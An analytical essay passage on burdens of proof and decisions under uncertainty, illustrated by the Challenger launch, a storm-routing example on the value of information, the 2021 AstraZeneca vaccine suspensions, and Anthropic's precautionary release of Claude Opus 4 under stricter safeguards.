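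The same reversal happened a few hours later over ice that had formed on the launch tower overnight. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, didn't know where the ice would go when the engines fired, and one of its vice presidents told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as a recommendation against launching. It would normally have been one, because contractors usually had to prove that a launch was safe, as another Rockwell vice president said. The ice played no part in the accident, but the Commission still called the decision to launch in those conditions questionable. That seems right, since the managers could not have known that the ice would do no harm.

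### What the earlier flights showed

During the conference the managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had suffered O-ring damage. These ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The managers left out the flights without damage, and the Presidential Commission found that a pattern appeared when these were included. All four flights at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If damage were unrelated to temperature, seven damaged flights out of 24 would include the four coldest only about once in 300 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it relies on a dividing line chosen after seeing the data, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

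In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, the introduction of which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. They asked what would have constituted proof that launching was unsafe, and held that the answer has to be a probability. Their data came from 23 earlier launches, one fewer than the Commission counted. They assumed that each of the six primary O-rings in the boosters' field joints had the same chance *q* of damage on a given flight, and that this chance depended on the temperature *t*:

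log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *bt*

This is a logistic regression, fitted by choosing the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed damage most probable. Simonoff (1999) tabulates the 23 flights, with nine damaged rings in all. Fitting the model to his table gives *a* = 5.085 and *b* = −0.1156. With these values, the chance of damage to any one ring is about 14 per cent at 60°F and 82 per cent at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger took off, two hours late.

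A damaged ring can still seal, and the secondary ring may hold if the primary one fails. Dalal and colleagues therefore also estimated the risk that a joint would fail catastrophically, which was at least 13 per cent at 31°F and at least 2 per cent at 60°F. The first figure is uncertain, because every earlier flight had been at least 22 degrees warmer and the trend might not have held at so low a temperature.

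If the risk was close to 13 per cent, the launch would probably have succeeded. Marshall's managers were in effect asking the engineers to prove that the motor would fail, which was probably false, but the engineers were still right to object. NASA gave little weight to figures like these at the time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames the accident partly on NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying that statistics "don't count for anything".

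### Two burdens of proof

The engineers were used to a rule that a launch should be stopped unless it was shown to be safe. The night before the Challenger launch, they had to work under a rule that it should go ahead unless it was shown to be unsafe. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence doesn't show whether a launch is safe, in which case the first rule stops the launch and the second allows it.

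| Status of launching | Stop unless shown safe | Go unless shown unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe | Launch | Launch |
| Undecided | Wait | Launch |
| Shown unsafe | Wait | Wait |

Suppose NASA's safety standard had allowed at most a 1 per cent chance of losing the shuttle. The evidence discussed that night did not settle whether a launch would meet it. In tests, O-rings had sealed with large pieces cut out of them, and at 30°F in a rig that was not a real joint. But the coldest test Mulloy knew of with the rings and their protective putty together was at 40°F. Thiokol could therefore truthfully call the data inconclusive and still recommend a launch. Under NASA's usual rule, inconclusive data would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

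Which rule is better depends on the losses. Let *r* be the probability that launching today destroys the shuttle, *L* the loss if it does, and *d* the loss from a delay, and suppose for now that waiting removes the danger. Launching has an expected loss of *rL* and waiting has a loss of *d*, so launching is better only if *r* is less than *d*/*L*. If a delay is a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, NASA should launch only when the risk is below one in 1,000. Someone who won't stop a launch until the probability of failure reaches 95 per cent is choosing as though a delay were 95 per cent as bad as the disaster.

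On the estimates by Dalal and colleagues, waiting for a warmer day would have reduced the risk from about 13 to about 2 per cent. Waiting was therefore better as long as the loss from delay was less than 11 per cent of *L*, the loss of the shuttle and seven lives. A few days' delay would have been a much smaller loss than that, so "stop unless shown safe" would have led to the right choice. Mulloy's worry about April was a reasonable objection to a permanent limit of 53°F, which would have ruled out many winter launches. But NASA could have waited without adopting a permanent limit. In the first call that day, Thiokol had suggested a delay until noon or the afternoon.

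The rule would also have prohibited a flight at 60°F, because a 2 per cent risk exceeds the supposed standard of 1 per cent. Read strictly, it would have grounded the shuttle until somebody redesigned the joint. Robert Ebeling, who managed part of the motor programme at Thiokol, did believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. He may have been right, but grounding the shuttle for many months involves far greater losses than waiting for a warm afternoon, and it needs its own comparison.

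A default can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In July 1985, after a primary ring in a different joint had failed to seal, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The constraint was supposed to stop the boosters from flying until somebody had dealt with the problem, but because of the waivers they were already flying unless somebody could show that they shouldn't.

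### When the default option is dangerous

Keeping a shuttle on the ground harms nobody aboard it. But suppose seven astronauts are stranded in orbit and this shuttle, with its own crew of seven, is the only one that can fetch them. If the launch fails, all fourteen die. With a 13 per cent risk of failure, launching in the cold leads to 0.13 × 14 = 1.82 expected deaths, compared with seven if the shuttle never launches.

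The rescuers can also wait for a warmer day, when the risk is 2 per cent. Let *s* be the chance that the stranded crew dies in the meantime, in which case nobody launches. The expected deaths from waiting are 7*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.28, which is less than the 1.82 expected from launching in the cold if *s* is below about 23 per cent. So the rescuers should wait unless the stranded crew is short of air.

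Neither burden of proof takes account of the air supply. Under "stop unless shown safe", the astronauts stay in orbit until they die, because no launch meets the standard. Under "go unless shown unsafe", people who think the launch has been neither shown safe nor shown unsafe would send the shuttle up at once, even if the crew could last a month. Each rule exempts one option from scrutiny because it is labelled "stop" or "go". The same problem arises whenever stopping also does harm, as it may when a regulator suspends a vaccine during an epidemic.

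If the default must also be proven safe, the stranded crew's rescuers have no option that passes, and like the miners' rescuers they must compare options that all fail. A burden of proof is better understood as a shortcut for people who have already made that comparison. Criminal courts presume innocence largely because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. NASA could presume against launching because delaying needlessly was a much smaller mistake than launching and losing the crew. Calling an option the default doesn't justify it if nobody has compared the two mistakes.

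### The price of a forecast

Waiting is often worthwhile because people may learn something useful in the meantime. The earlier example of the captain can illustrate how much that is worth. If the storm is in the strait, choosing the strait costs her $100,000 and choosing the bay costs $30,000. If the storm is not in the strait, the strait costs her nothing and the bay costs $50,000. The probability *p* that the storm is in the strait lies between 0.1 and 0.6.

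Suppose she can get a new forecast before choosing. If the storm is in the strait, the forecast gives a warning with a chance of 0.8. If the storm is elsewhere, it gives a false warning with a chance of 0.2. She plans to anchor if she hears a warning and to sail the strait otherwise. With the storm in the strait, her expected loss is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44. With the storm elsewhere it is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0 = 10. Overall it is

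10(1 − *p*) + 44*p* = 10 + 34*p*,

which runs from 13.4 to 30.4. Without the forecast, the lowest worst case she could arrange was 46.8, by going round the islands. Both the strait and the bay are now part of a plan that is better than going round at every admissible value of *p*.

The plan still breaches the owner's limit of 5 at every value of *p*, so, like each of the three routes, it is shown to be unsafe. Even a perfect forecast would not certify it. A captain who always knew where the storm was would lose 30 when it was in the strait and nothing otherwise, an average of 30*p*, which is within the limit only if *p* is no more than one sixth. To do better, she would need a more sheltered bay. The forecast cuts her worst expected loss by about a third, but somebody who asked only whether it could certify a route would decide it was useless.

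How much she should pay for the forecast, in fees or in hours at sea, depends on *p*.

| *p* | Lowest expected loss without the forecast | Lowest expected loss with it | Most the forecast is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 (strait) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 35 (strait) | 21.9 | 13.1 |
| 0.417 | 41.7 (strait or anchor) | 24.2 | 17.5 |
| 0.6 | 38 (anchor) | 30.4 | 7.6 |

When *p* is 0.1, the forecast is worth nothing, because a storm is so unlikely that she should sail through the strait even after a warning. The forecast is worth most when the strait and the bay are equally good choices, because she is then most likely to choose the wrong one. At a price above 17.5, it is too expensive whatever *p* is. At a lower price, she may not be able to tell from the evidence whether it is worth buying.

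A captain who follows Gamma-maximin would value the forecast at 16.4, because it lowers her worst expected loss from 46.8 to 30.4. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) distinguishes this kind of value, which is specific to a decision rule, from the range of values in the last column, and shows that the Gamma-maximin value can be higher than any figure in that range. Two people with the same evidence and the same losses may therefore disagree about whether a test is worth running, merely because they use different rules.

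### Good's theorem

None of the figures in the last column is negative, which follows from a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. If an agent maximises expected utility and loses nothing by getting evidence, she never expects to do worse by looking at it before she chooses, and she expects to do better if some result would lead her to choose differently.

The proof is short. Let *P*(*e*) be the probability of each result *e*, and *L*(*a* | *e*) the expected loss of option *a* once she knows that result. Then

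min over *a* of Σ *P*(*e*) *L*(*a* | *e*) ≥ Σ *P*(*e*) × min over *a* of *L*(*a* | *e*).

The left-hand side is the captain's expected loss if she settles on one option in advance, and the right-hand side is her expected loss if she picks the best option for each result. The right-hand side can't be larger, because she is free to pick the same option every time. For example, if *p* is 0.35, she hears a warning 41 per cent of the time and then expects to lose 36.3 at anchor. The rest of the time she expects to lose 11.9 in the strait. The average is 21.9, compared with 35 if she sails the strait regardless.

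Thiokol and NASA already had the records of flights without O-ring damage and could have added them to the chart without causing any delay.

The theorem rests on assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its unqualified conclusion clearly false. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three conditions: the agent's choice must not alter the probabilities of the states, she must later choose in the way she now plans to, and she must have a single standard probability distribution. It also credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that information can do harm through how other people react to it. If other ships notice the captain asking for a forecast and fill the bay before she gets there, asking may leave her worse off.

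Good also assumed that the agent will revise her probabilities correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people have good reasons to doubt that they will, and that someone with such doubts may be rationally required to turn down free, relevant evidence. Suppose *p* is 0.1 and the captain knows that she will panic and anchor whenever she hears a warning. She expects to lose 13.4 with the forecast and only 10 without it, so she should leave the radio off.

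### Refusing free evidence

An agent who uses a range of probabilities can have reason to refuse evidence even if she makes no mistakes and nobody else reacts. Suppose the captain now has good records showing that *p* is exactly 0.3. Her expected losses are 30 for the strait, 41.4 for going round and 44 for anchoring, so she should sail the strait. She also has an old instrument whose needle points left half the time and right half the time. The needle's direction may be related to storms, but she has no idea which direction is the bad sign or how strong the connection is.

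If the needle points left, the probability that the storm is in the strait could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. It would be 0 if the storm is there only on days when the needle points right, and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 if the storm is there only on days when it points left. The range is the same if the needle points right. Whatever she sees, looking replaces her exact probability with a wide range, which statisticians call *dilation*.

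Gamma-maximin handles this badly. Over a range from 0 to 0.6, the highest expected losses are 60 for the strait, 46.8 for going round and 50 for anchoring, so the captain must go round once she looks at the needle. She can foresee this. Her average loss from going round is 41.4, compared with 30 if she never looks, so under the rule she would accept an extra loss of up to 11.4 to keep the instrument covered.

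The loss can be even greater. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) considers someone who must guess whether an event happens. She knows its exact probability, but then sees a signal whose connection to the event is unknown. After the signal, every probability from 0 to 1 is admissible, and under the cautious rule she guesses at random. If the event was 99 per cent likely before the signal, she would be right 99 times in 100 by ignoring it, compared with 50 by guessing at random.

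*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) accepts that dilation itself can be quite reasonable, since the captain doesn't know what a needle pointing left means. The trouble comes from combining dilation with a rule that prepares for the worst. As in the earlier bets on a coin toss, Gamma-maximin recommends a plan, here to sail the strait whatever the needle shows, but forbids her to carry it out once she has seen the needle. She must assume the worst about a needle pointing left, and would have had to do the same if it had pointed right, although no single connection between needle and storm makes both readings bad signs.

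The problem extends beyond Gamma-maximin. Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2015) shows that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision theories now available. For example, E-admissibility permits a captain who has looked at the needle to choose either the strait or the bay, and a captain who picks the bay each time will lose 44 on average instead of 30. Bradley and Steele find it compelling that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence and that rational people may have imprecise beliefs, and they regard the conflict between the two as a real puzzle.

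Applying E-admissibility to whole plans, as with Elga's bets, removes the difficulty here. "Anchor whatever the needle shows" is never the best plan when *p* is 0.3, but sailing the strait is still permitted after either reading.

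## The AstraZeneca vaccine in 2021: precaution when stopping also does harm

NASA's managers could have waited for a warmer day without doing much harm. But health authorities that stop a vaccine during an epidemic leave people exposed to the disease, so they can't treat stopping as the safe default. European regulators faced this problem in March 2021, when a small number of people developed dangerous blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine.

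### The first reports and the suspensions

Concern first arose in Austria, where the national authority suspended a batch of the vaccine after one person developed multiple clots and died ten days after vaccination and another was hospitalised with a clot in the lungs. On 10 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, issued the first of several notices titled *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). The agency had received 22 reports of clots among 3 million recipients, no more than expected in the general population. By the next day it had 30 reports among nearly 5 million recipients, and it advised that vaccination could continue during the investigation.

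Denmark suspended all use of the vaccine on 11 March, and Iceland and Norway followed the same day, according to Medical Xpress' *Countries halting AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021). Søren Brostrøm, the head of Denmark's National Board of Health, acknowledged that the suspension had a drawback. "Right now we need all the vaccines we can get," he said, as quoted in pharmaphorum's *EU regulators probe safety of AstraZeneca vaccine batch after blood clot reports*.

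Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspended the vaccine on 15 March. The Nomad Today reported seven cases of clots in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinations in Germany, and SABC News' *Germany pauses AstraZeneca COVID-19 shots as a precaution* reported that three of the seven patients had died. The German regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, wrote in *Temporary Suspension of Vaccination with COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) that since 11 March its experts had noticed a striking number of these clots in patients who were also short of platelets, the cells that help blood clot.

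That combination is so rare that a few extra cases make no visible difference to a count of all clots, so EMA's normal totals were no evidence that this harm was absent. The signal appeared only when somebody counted cases of the combination separately.

PBS's *Major European nations suspend use of AstraZeneca vaccine* reports that the suspensions came as infections surged and countries tightened restrictions on schools and businesses. Italy's regulator suspended the vaccine less than a day after calling the alarm unjustified.

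### What EMA and the British authorities found

EMA reported its preliminary findings on 18 March, when about 20 million people in the UK and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. It had reviewed 18 cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain and seven of clots in many vessels at once. Nine of the 25 patients had died. Twelve people under 50 had developed the brain clots within 14 days of vaccination, compared with 1.35 expected from pre-pandemic figures.

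If such clots occurred independently and at the expected rate, the probability of 12 or more cases would be about 1 in 45 million. EMA warned that the background rate was hard to estimate, partly because COVID-19 itself causes clots. Even if the true rate were three times the estimate, the probability would be only about 1 in 1,000. EMA concluded that a causal link was possible but unproven, and that the benefits still outweighed the risks. It also arranged for warnings so that patients with symptoms would seek help quickly.

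The next day the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut put the rate in Germany at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations. EMA reported on 31 March, in the notice *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*, that it had still not identified age or sex as a risk factor and that its safety committee would probably issue a new recommendation at its meeting of 6 to 9 April. According to EMA's *Assessment report* (2021), the agency then concluded that a link was possible, and the European Commission asked it for a further analysis by age and sex.

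Britain had given far more doses. On 7 April the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said it had received 79 reports of clots with low platelets by the end of March, after 20.2 million doses, or about four per million. Nineteen of the patients had died, eleven of them under 50, including three under 30. The MHRA did not recommend an age limit.

On the same day, JCVI (2021), the committee that advises the British government on vaccination, instead advised offering healthy adults under 30 another vaccine if one was available. They could still choose AstraZeneca's to get protection sooner. On 7 May, *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) extended this preference to healthy people aged 30 to 39. By then the MHRA had received 242 reports, or 10.5 per million doses, according to Specialist Pharmacy Service's *JCVI advises on COVID-19 vaccine for people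 aged under 40*.

### Clots caused and intensive care prevented

On 7 April 2021 the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that works on explaining risk, published *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine*. It estimated how many clots the vaccine would cause in 100,000 people of each age, and how many intensive care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks, at three levels of exposure: 2 new infections per 10,000 people a day (roughly the UK in March), 6 (February) and 20 (the peak of the second wave). The table gives these estimates.

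| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented, low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

Among people in their twenties with low exposure, the vaccine causes more clots than the number of admissions it prevents. In all the other cases, it prevents more admissions than it causes clots. For people in their twenties, the two numbers are equal at around 3 infections per 10,000 people a day, which is between the February and March levels.

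An average over all ages would have hidden the differences between age groups. At low exposure, vaccinating 100,000 people in each of the five age groups prevents about 34 admissions in total and causes three clots, which makes the decision look easy.

The comparison treats a clot and a stay in intensive care as about equally bad. It leaves out long COVID, ordinary hospital stays and the infections that vaccinated people don't pass on. The 16-week period also affects the result, because the risk of a clot comes once while the protection continues. At constant low exposure, the two figures for people in their twenties would be equal after about 22 weeks.

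The Winton Centre also pointed out that the decision depends on which other vaccines are available, and how soon. It assumed that the vaccine prevents 80 per cent of admissions, so preventing 0.8 admissions means that an unvaccinated group would have 1.0 and a vaccinated group 0.2. Suppose that an equally effective vaccine without the clot risk will arrive in four weeks, and that both vaccines protect people at once. The next table uses the Centre's figures to compare the options, adding clots and admissions together per 100,000 people over 16 weeks.

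| Option | Aged 20–29, low exposure | Aged 20–29, high exposure | Aged 60–69, low exposure | Aged 60–69, high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca now | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 32.1 |
| Other vaccine in four weeks | 0.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 63.9 |
| No vaccine | 1.0 | 8.6 | 17.6 | 159.6 |

Suppose the safety standard is at most three serious harms per 100,000. At low exposure, every option meets it for people in their twenties, but none does for people in their sixties. Young people therefore can't tell from the standard that one option is three times as risky as another, and applying it would deny the vaccine to the people who need it most.

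The second table also shows how the MHRA and JCVI could reach different conclusions from the same reports. The MHRA judged whether the vaccine's benefits exceeded its risks. JCVI also asked whether some people would do better with another vaccine. A 25-year-old can be better off with the AstraZeneca vaccine than with none, but better off still waiting four weeks for a different one.

The older people are, the shorter the wait worth accepting for a clot-free vaccine. At low exposure, the break-even wait is about 22 weeks for people in their twenties, nearly five weeks for those in their thirties, ten days for those in their forties and less than two days for those in their sixties.

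### The precautionary principle

Germany's health minister called the suspension "purely precautionary". The *precautionary principle*, which originated in environmental policy, has weak and strong versions. Under a well-known weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to the vaccine, this means regulators need not wait for proof that it causes clots before acting. That seems right, but it doesn't tell them whether to suspend the vaccine, restrict it or print a warning.

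A strong version of the precautionary principle requires regulators to stop any activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows that it is safe. Like NASA's usual rule, it puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids every option, including inaction. In this case, it forbids both vaccination, which might cause fatal clots, and suspension, which exposes people to a fatal disease. It also forbids switching to the Pfizer vaccine, because the MHRA had two reports of similar clots after about 11 million first doses of that vaccine. Two reports are weak evidence, but under a strong version a possible harm is enough to rule out an option.

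Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle appeals to people because they notice some risks and overlook others. Patients who developed clots after vaccination could be identified, but nobody could identify the people whom an earlier dose would have kept out of intensive care. The Winton Centre observed that harm from a vaccine also feels particularly acute because people are healthy when they take it.

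By mid-March 2021 the vaccination programmes were running, and stopping them took a decision, so it's hard to say whether continuing or stopping counts as leaving things alone. This is a problem for defenders of the precautionary principle, who could otherwise confine it to new activities and exempt inaction.

### Three attempts to repair it

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) limits worst-case reasoning to choices that meet conditions adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. The decision makers must lack reliable probabilities. They must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the dangers must be realistic, so that a purely imagined disaster can't trigger the principle.

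The regulators' choice did not meet these conditions. They had only a rough idea of how often the clots occurred, but they knew a good deal about how COVID-19 affected people of different ages. They also cared very much about gains above the minimum, since the purpose of the programme was to protect people from the disease. No option guaranteed an acceptable minimum, because someone might die under each of them. Gardiner's version therefore rules out none of their options. This avoids paralysis but gives the regulators limited help, because they still have to find another rule.

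Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), keeps a broader role for the principle but requires precautions to be proportional, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the principle does not forbid it on the same grounds as the danger. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions.

If a plausible risk of deaths is enough to stop a vaccine, consistency requires that it also be enough to stop a suspension that leaves older people unprotected. Offering people under 30 a different vaccine without much delay meets this requirement more easily. Efficiency is a reason to prefer measures such as the EMA's warnings, which have few drawbacks and let the programme continue.

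It is hard to decide how much evidence of how much harm should trigger the precautionary principle. If any report of a death is enough, the two reports about Pfizer's vaccine may rule out the alternative too, leaving no consistent precaution. Steel allows the trigger to vary with the problem, so regulators can raise it until some precaution is consistent. But they then have to compare the harms to choose between triggers that favour different precautions.

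Sven Ove Hansson, who writes on the philosophy of risk, gives the simpler advice to apply the same test to each alternative. Regulators who count an unproven link with clots against vaccination must also count the proven effects of COVID-19 against suspension, and if they demand evidence that the vaccine is safe for people of 65, they must also demand evidence that people of that age are safe without it. This is the most useful of the three repairs because it makes regulators assess the option they had neglected. It still doesn't rank options that all fail the test, and for people in their sixties every option in the second table would fail a strict test.

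### Peterson's impossibility result

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more fundamental objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He stated the principle as a precise decision rule and proved that it conflicts with other conditions that most people accept. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024), Stewart sets out two forms of the proof and extends both.

Under one form of the precautionary principle, an agent should prefer whichever of two options is less likely to lead to a catastrophe, and be indifferent if they are equally likely to do so. Peterson combined this with a condition he called covariance: other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better.

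Suppose that two outbreaks are possible, one killing a hundred people and one killing a thousand, and that both count as catastrophes. Policy A has a 2 per cent chance of the smaller outbreak and a 1 per cent chance of the larger. Policy B has a 1 per cent chance of the smaller and a 2 per cent chance of the larger. Each policy has a 3 per cent chance of a catastrophe, so the principle requires indifference between them. But A makes the larger outbreak less likely, so covariance favours A, and the agent can't both prefer A and be indifferent.

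A defender of the principle can drop the clause about indifference and say that other considerations may break ties. Peterson's other proof therefore uses a weaker principle. It applies only if the possible catastrophes are equally bad, their chances are not negligible, and one option is sufficiently more likely than the other to lead to catastrophe. The agent should then prefer the less dangerous option.

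This principle conflicts with a condition about trade-offs, which Peterson called Archimedean. The condition says that if a worse but non-catastrophic outcome becomes more likely and a better one less likely, some non-negligible reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for it. For example, a town might have two plans, each of which could end in normal life, a year of restrictions or a disastrous outbreak. Plan A makes the year of restrictions more likely, and plan B makes the outbreak more likely. According to the trade-off condition, the two plans are equally good for some values of these probabilities. According to the principle, A is better as long as the extra danger in B is large enough to count.

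Peterson's original proofs also assumed that the agent can rank all the options, and that an option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected in 2017 that these results don't cover the cases where people want to use the precautionary principle, because in those cases the agent often can't compare likelihoods (deep uncertainty) or outcomes (incommensurable values). Steel had complained earlier that nobody could say, without being arbitrary, exactly how much extra chance of catastrophe an ordinary benefit would offset.

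Stewart answers these objections by showing that the conflicts remain under much weaker assumptions. He allows that some events can't be compared in likelihood and that some outcomes can't be compared in value, such as the life of a person of eighty and the life of a child of ten. He replaces preference with an account only of which options an agent may choose, and he needs neither the complete ranking nor the assumption about outcomes in every state.

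The extended version of the trade-off proof requires only one pair of options for which the agent may choose the one with the sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe, without any exact offset. A defender must therefore hold that no such pair exists, however great the riskier option's other benefits, and not just that many risks and values are hard to compare.

That is a serious drawback, and Stewart seems right that appeals to uncertainty alone don't avoid it. But his result applies to the principle as a rule for choosing between options. It doesn't affect the Rio version, which only rules out a bad excuse for delay. Stewart acknowledges that people who don't treat the principle as a formal decision rule may think Peterson refuted a straw man.

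### Caution after the comparison

Stewart contrasts the principle with a form of Levi's rule, the rule under which the captain anchored in the bay. The agent weighs trade-offs before applying caution, first keeping only the E-admissible options and then using Gamma-maximin to choose among them.

The second table can show what the rule recommends for people in their twenties. Suppose regulators know that exposure over the next 16 weeks will be either low or high but can't put a probability on either. Having no vaccine is never best, so they exclude it. Waiting four weeks is best if the probability of high exposure is below about 0.59, and taking AstraZeneca's vaccine now is best if it is above that. The worst expected loss is 3.5 for waiting and 2.8 for taking the vaccine now, so the cautious choice is to take it now, even though it may cause clots.

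If the regulators can rule out anything above medium exposure, the recommendation reverses. At medium exposure, waiting leads to 1.1 serious harms per 100,000 and taking the vaccine now leads to about 1.7. Waiting is then best at every exposure level in the range, so the choice doesn't require a precautionary rule. The calculation depends on current infection levels, vaccine supply and models of a possible future wave, and JCVI's advice of 7 May relied on all three.

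Paul Bartha and his co-authors would reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and maximising expected utility second. Stewart thinks that committed supporters of precaution may prefer this. He also notes the complaint that both approaches, by giving one test priority over the other, rule out a small sacrifice elsewhere for a very large gain in security, and vice versa.

### What the regulators did

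The authorities compared options, restricted the vaccine by group and set dates for review, rather than trying to certify any option as safe. EMA's later comparison, *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*, covered different ages and monthly infection rates of 55, 401 and 886 per 100,000 people, and found that the benefits grew with both age and infection rate. National authorities could therefore reach different decisions even if they agreed about the risk of clots.

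Regulators who ask only whether a vaccine is safe miss a middle option, which is to restrict it by group. Britain kept AstraZeneca's vaccine for those who gained most from it and steered younger people towards another. Germany did something similar with second doses. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2021) reported a recommendation that people under 60 who had received one dose of AstraZeneca's vaccine should have a different kind for their second.

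Such limits have drawbacks. Estimates for each group rest on fewer cases than an estimate for everyone, and JCVI acknowledged that the rate of clots by age was highly uncertain. Early reports can also be misleading about which groups are at risk. Most of the patients EMA reviewed in March were women, but it cautioned that some countries had vaccinated more young women than others. By 6 May, the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) found no statistically significant difference between the sexes in the British reports, so restricting the vaccine only for women would have left young men exposed to a similar risk.

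The review dates kept temporary measures from becoming permanent by neglect. Germany's suspension was due to end when EMA finished its evaluation, and EMA reported three days later. This arrangement is better than the formal constraint on the shuttle's boosters, which a manager waived flight after flight.

The suspensions for all ages are harder to defend. Delaying a dose only postpones the risk of a clot, unless the authorities learn something in the meantime that changes who receives the vaccine or how doctors treat patients. Among people in their sixties at medium exposure, a week's delay leads to about 2.6 more admissions to intensive care per 100,000, compared with 0.2 clots from the vaccine. Even if the clots were ten times as common as the Winton Centre estimated, the delay would still do more harm. For people in their twenties, a week's delay leads to only 0.14 more admissions, compared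 with 1.1 clots.

The regulators did not have these figures on 15 March, and infection rates varied between countries. But the regulators already knew that COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people, and EMA could examine the reports while vaccination continued. Pausing the vaccine only for young people during that review would have been easier to justify than pausing it for everybody. The German suspension was short, which limited the damage.

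### What later reports changed

The British estimate of four clots per million doses rose to 10.5 in four weeks. Chance alone doesn't explain the rise, because with 79 cases in 20.2 million doses, the usual 95 per cent range is about 3 to 5 per million. That range assumes that doctors had recognised and reported every case, and that later recipients would resemble earlier ones. As in Manski's drug trial with missing patients, a large sample didn't remove the main uncertainty. Germany's March estimate of 10 per million was closer to the later British figure than the earlier British estimate was, though it came from far fewer doses.

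Denmark had even less evidence. The Danish Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* reports two cases under investigation among more than 140,000 recipients. Even if both cases were genuine, those numbers alone are consistent with any rate from about 2 to 50 per million.

Meanwhile, infections in Britain were falling. By the end of April there were about 0.6 new infections per 10,000 people a day, less than a third of the March level. Scaling down the earlier figures in proportion gives about 0.8 admissions prevented per 100,000 people in their thirties, no more than April's estimate of 0.8 clots. The reported rate of clots had also risen, so it made sense for JCVI to extend its preference to that age group in May. The MHRA now described the benefits and risks for younger people as "more finely balanced".

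JCVI may still have been right to leave people in their thirties out of its April advice. If the rise in reported clots was spread evenly across ages, April's estimate for that group should have been about 2.1 clots per 100,000 instead of 0.8. At March's infection level, the vaccine would still have prevented 2.7 admissions. But a healthy 35-year-old who could have had another vaccine within a few weeks would have done better to wait. For people in their sixties, the same correction raises the estimate from 0.2 clots to about 0.5, compared with 14.1 admissions prevented.

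## Claude Opus 4 and its successors: releasing a model when danger cannot be ruled out

The vaccine regulators' best options lay between giving the vaccine to everyone and giving it to no one. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic took a similar middle course when it released a new model, Claude Opus 4, with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic had not determined that the model could give a novice dangerous help with biological weapons, but it could not rule this out.

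Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules dating from 2023, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. One threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Models well below the threshold needed only the baseline protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), while those that reached it needed the stricter ASL-3.

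Anthropic said it also had to apply the higher level until it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Like NASA's usual launch rule, this put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to take less care. Unlike NASA, which kept an unproven shuttle on the ground, Anthropic could still release an unproven model with more safeguards. The company called its decision precautionary and said it might remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. By its own account, though, the policy required those protections until the threshold had been ruled out.

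### The evidence on Opus 4

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of test. A *rule-out* test is meant to show that a model is below a threshold, because a model that fails it can't do the more dangerous thing either. *Rule-in* tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, are harder to run, partly because they usually need human participants.

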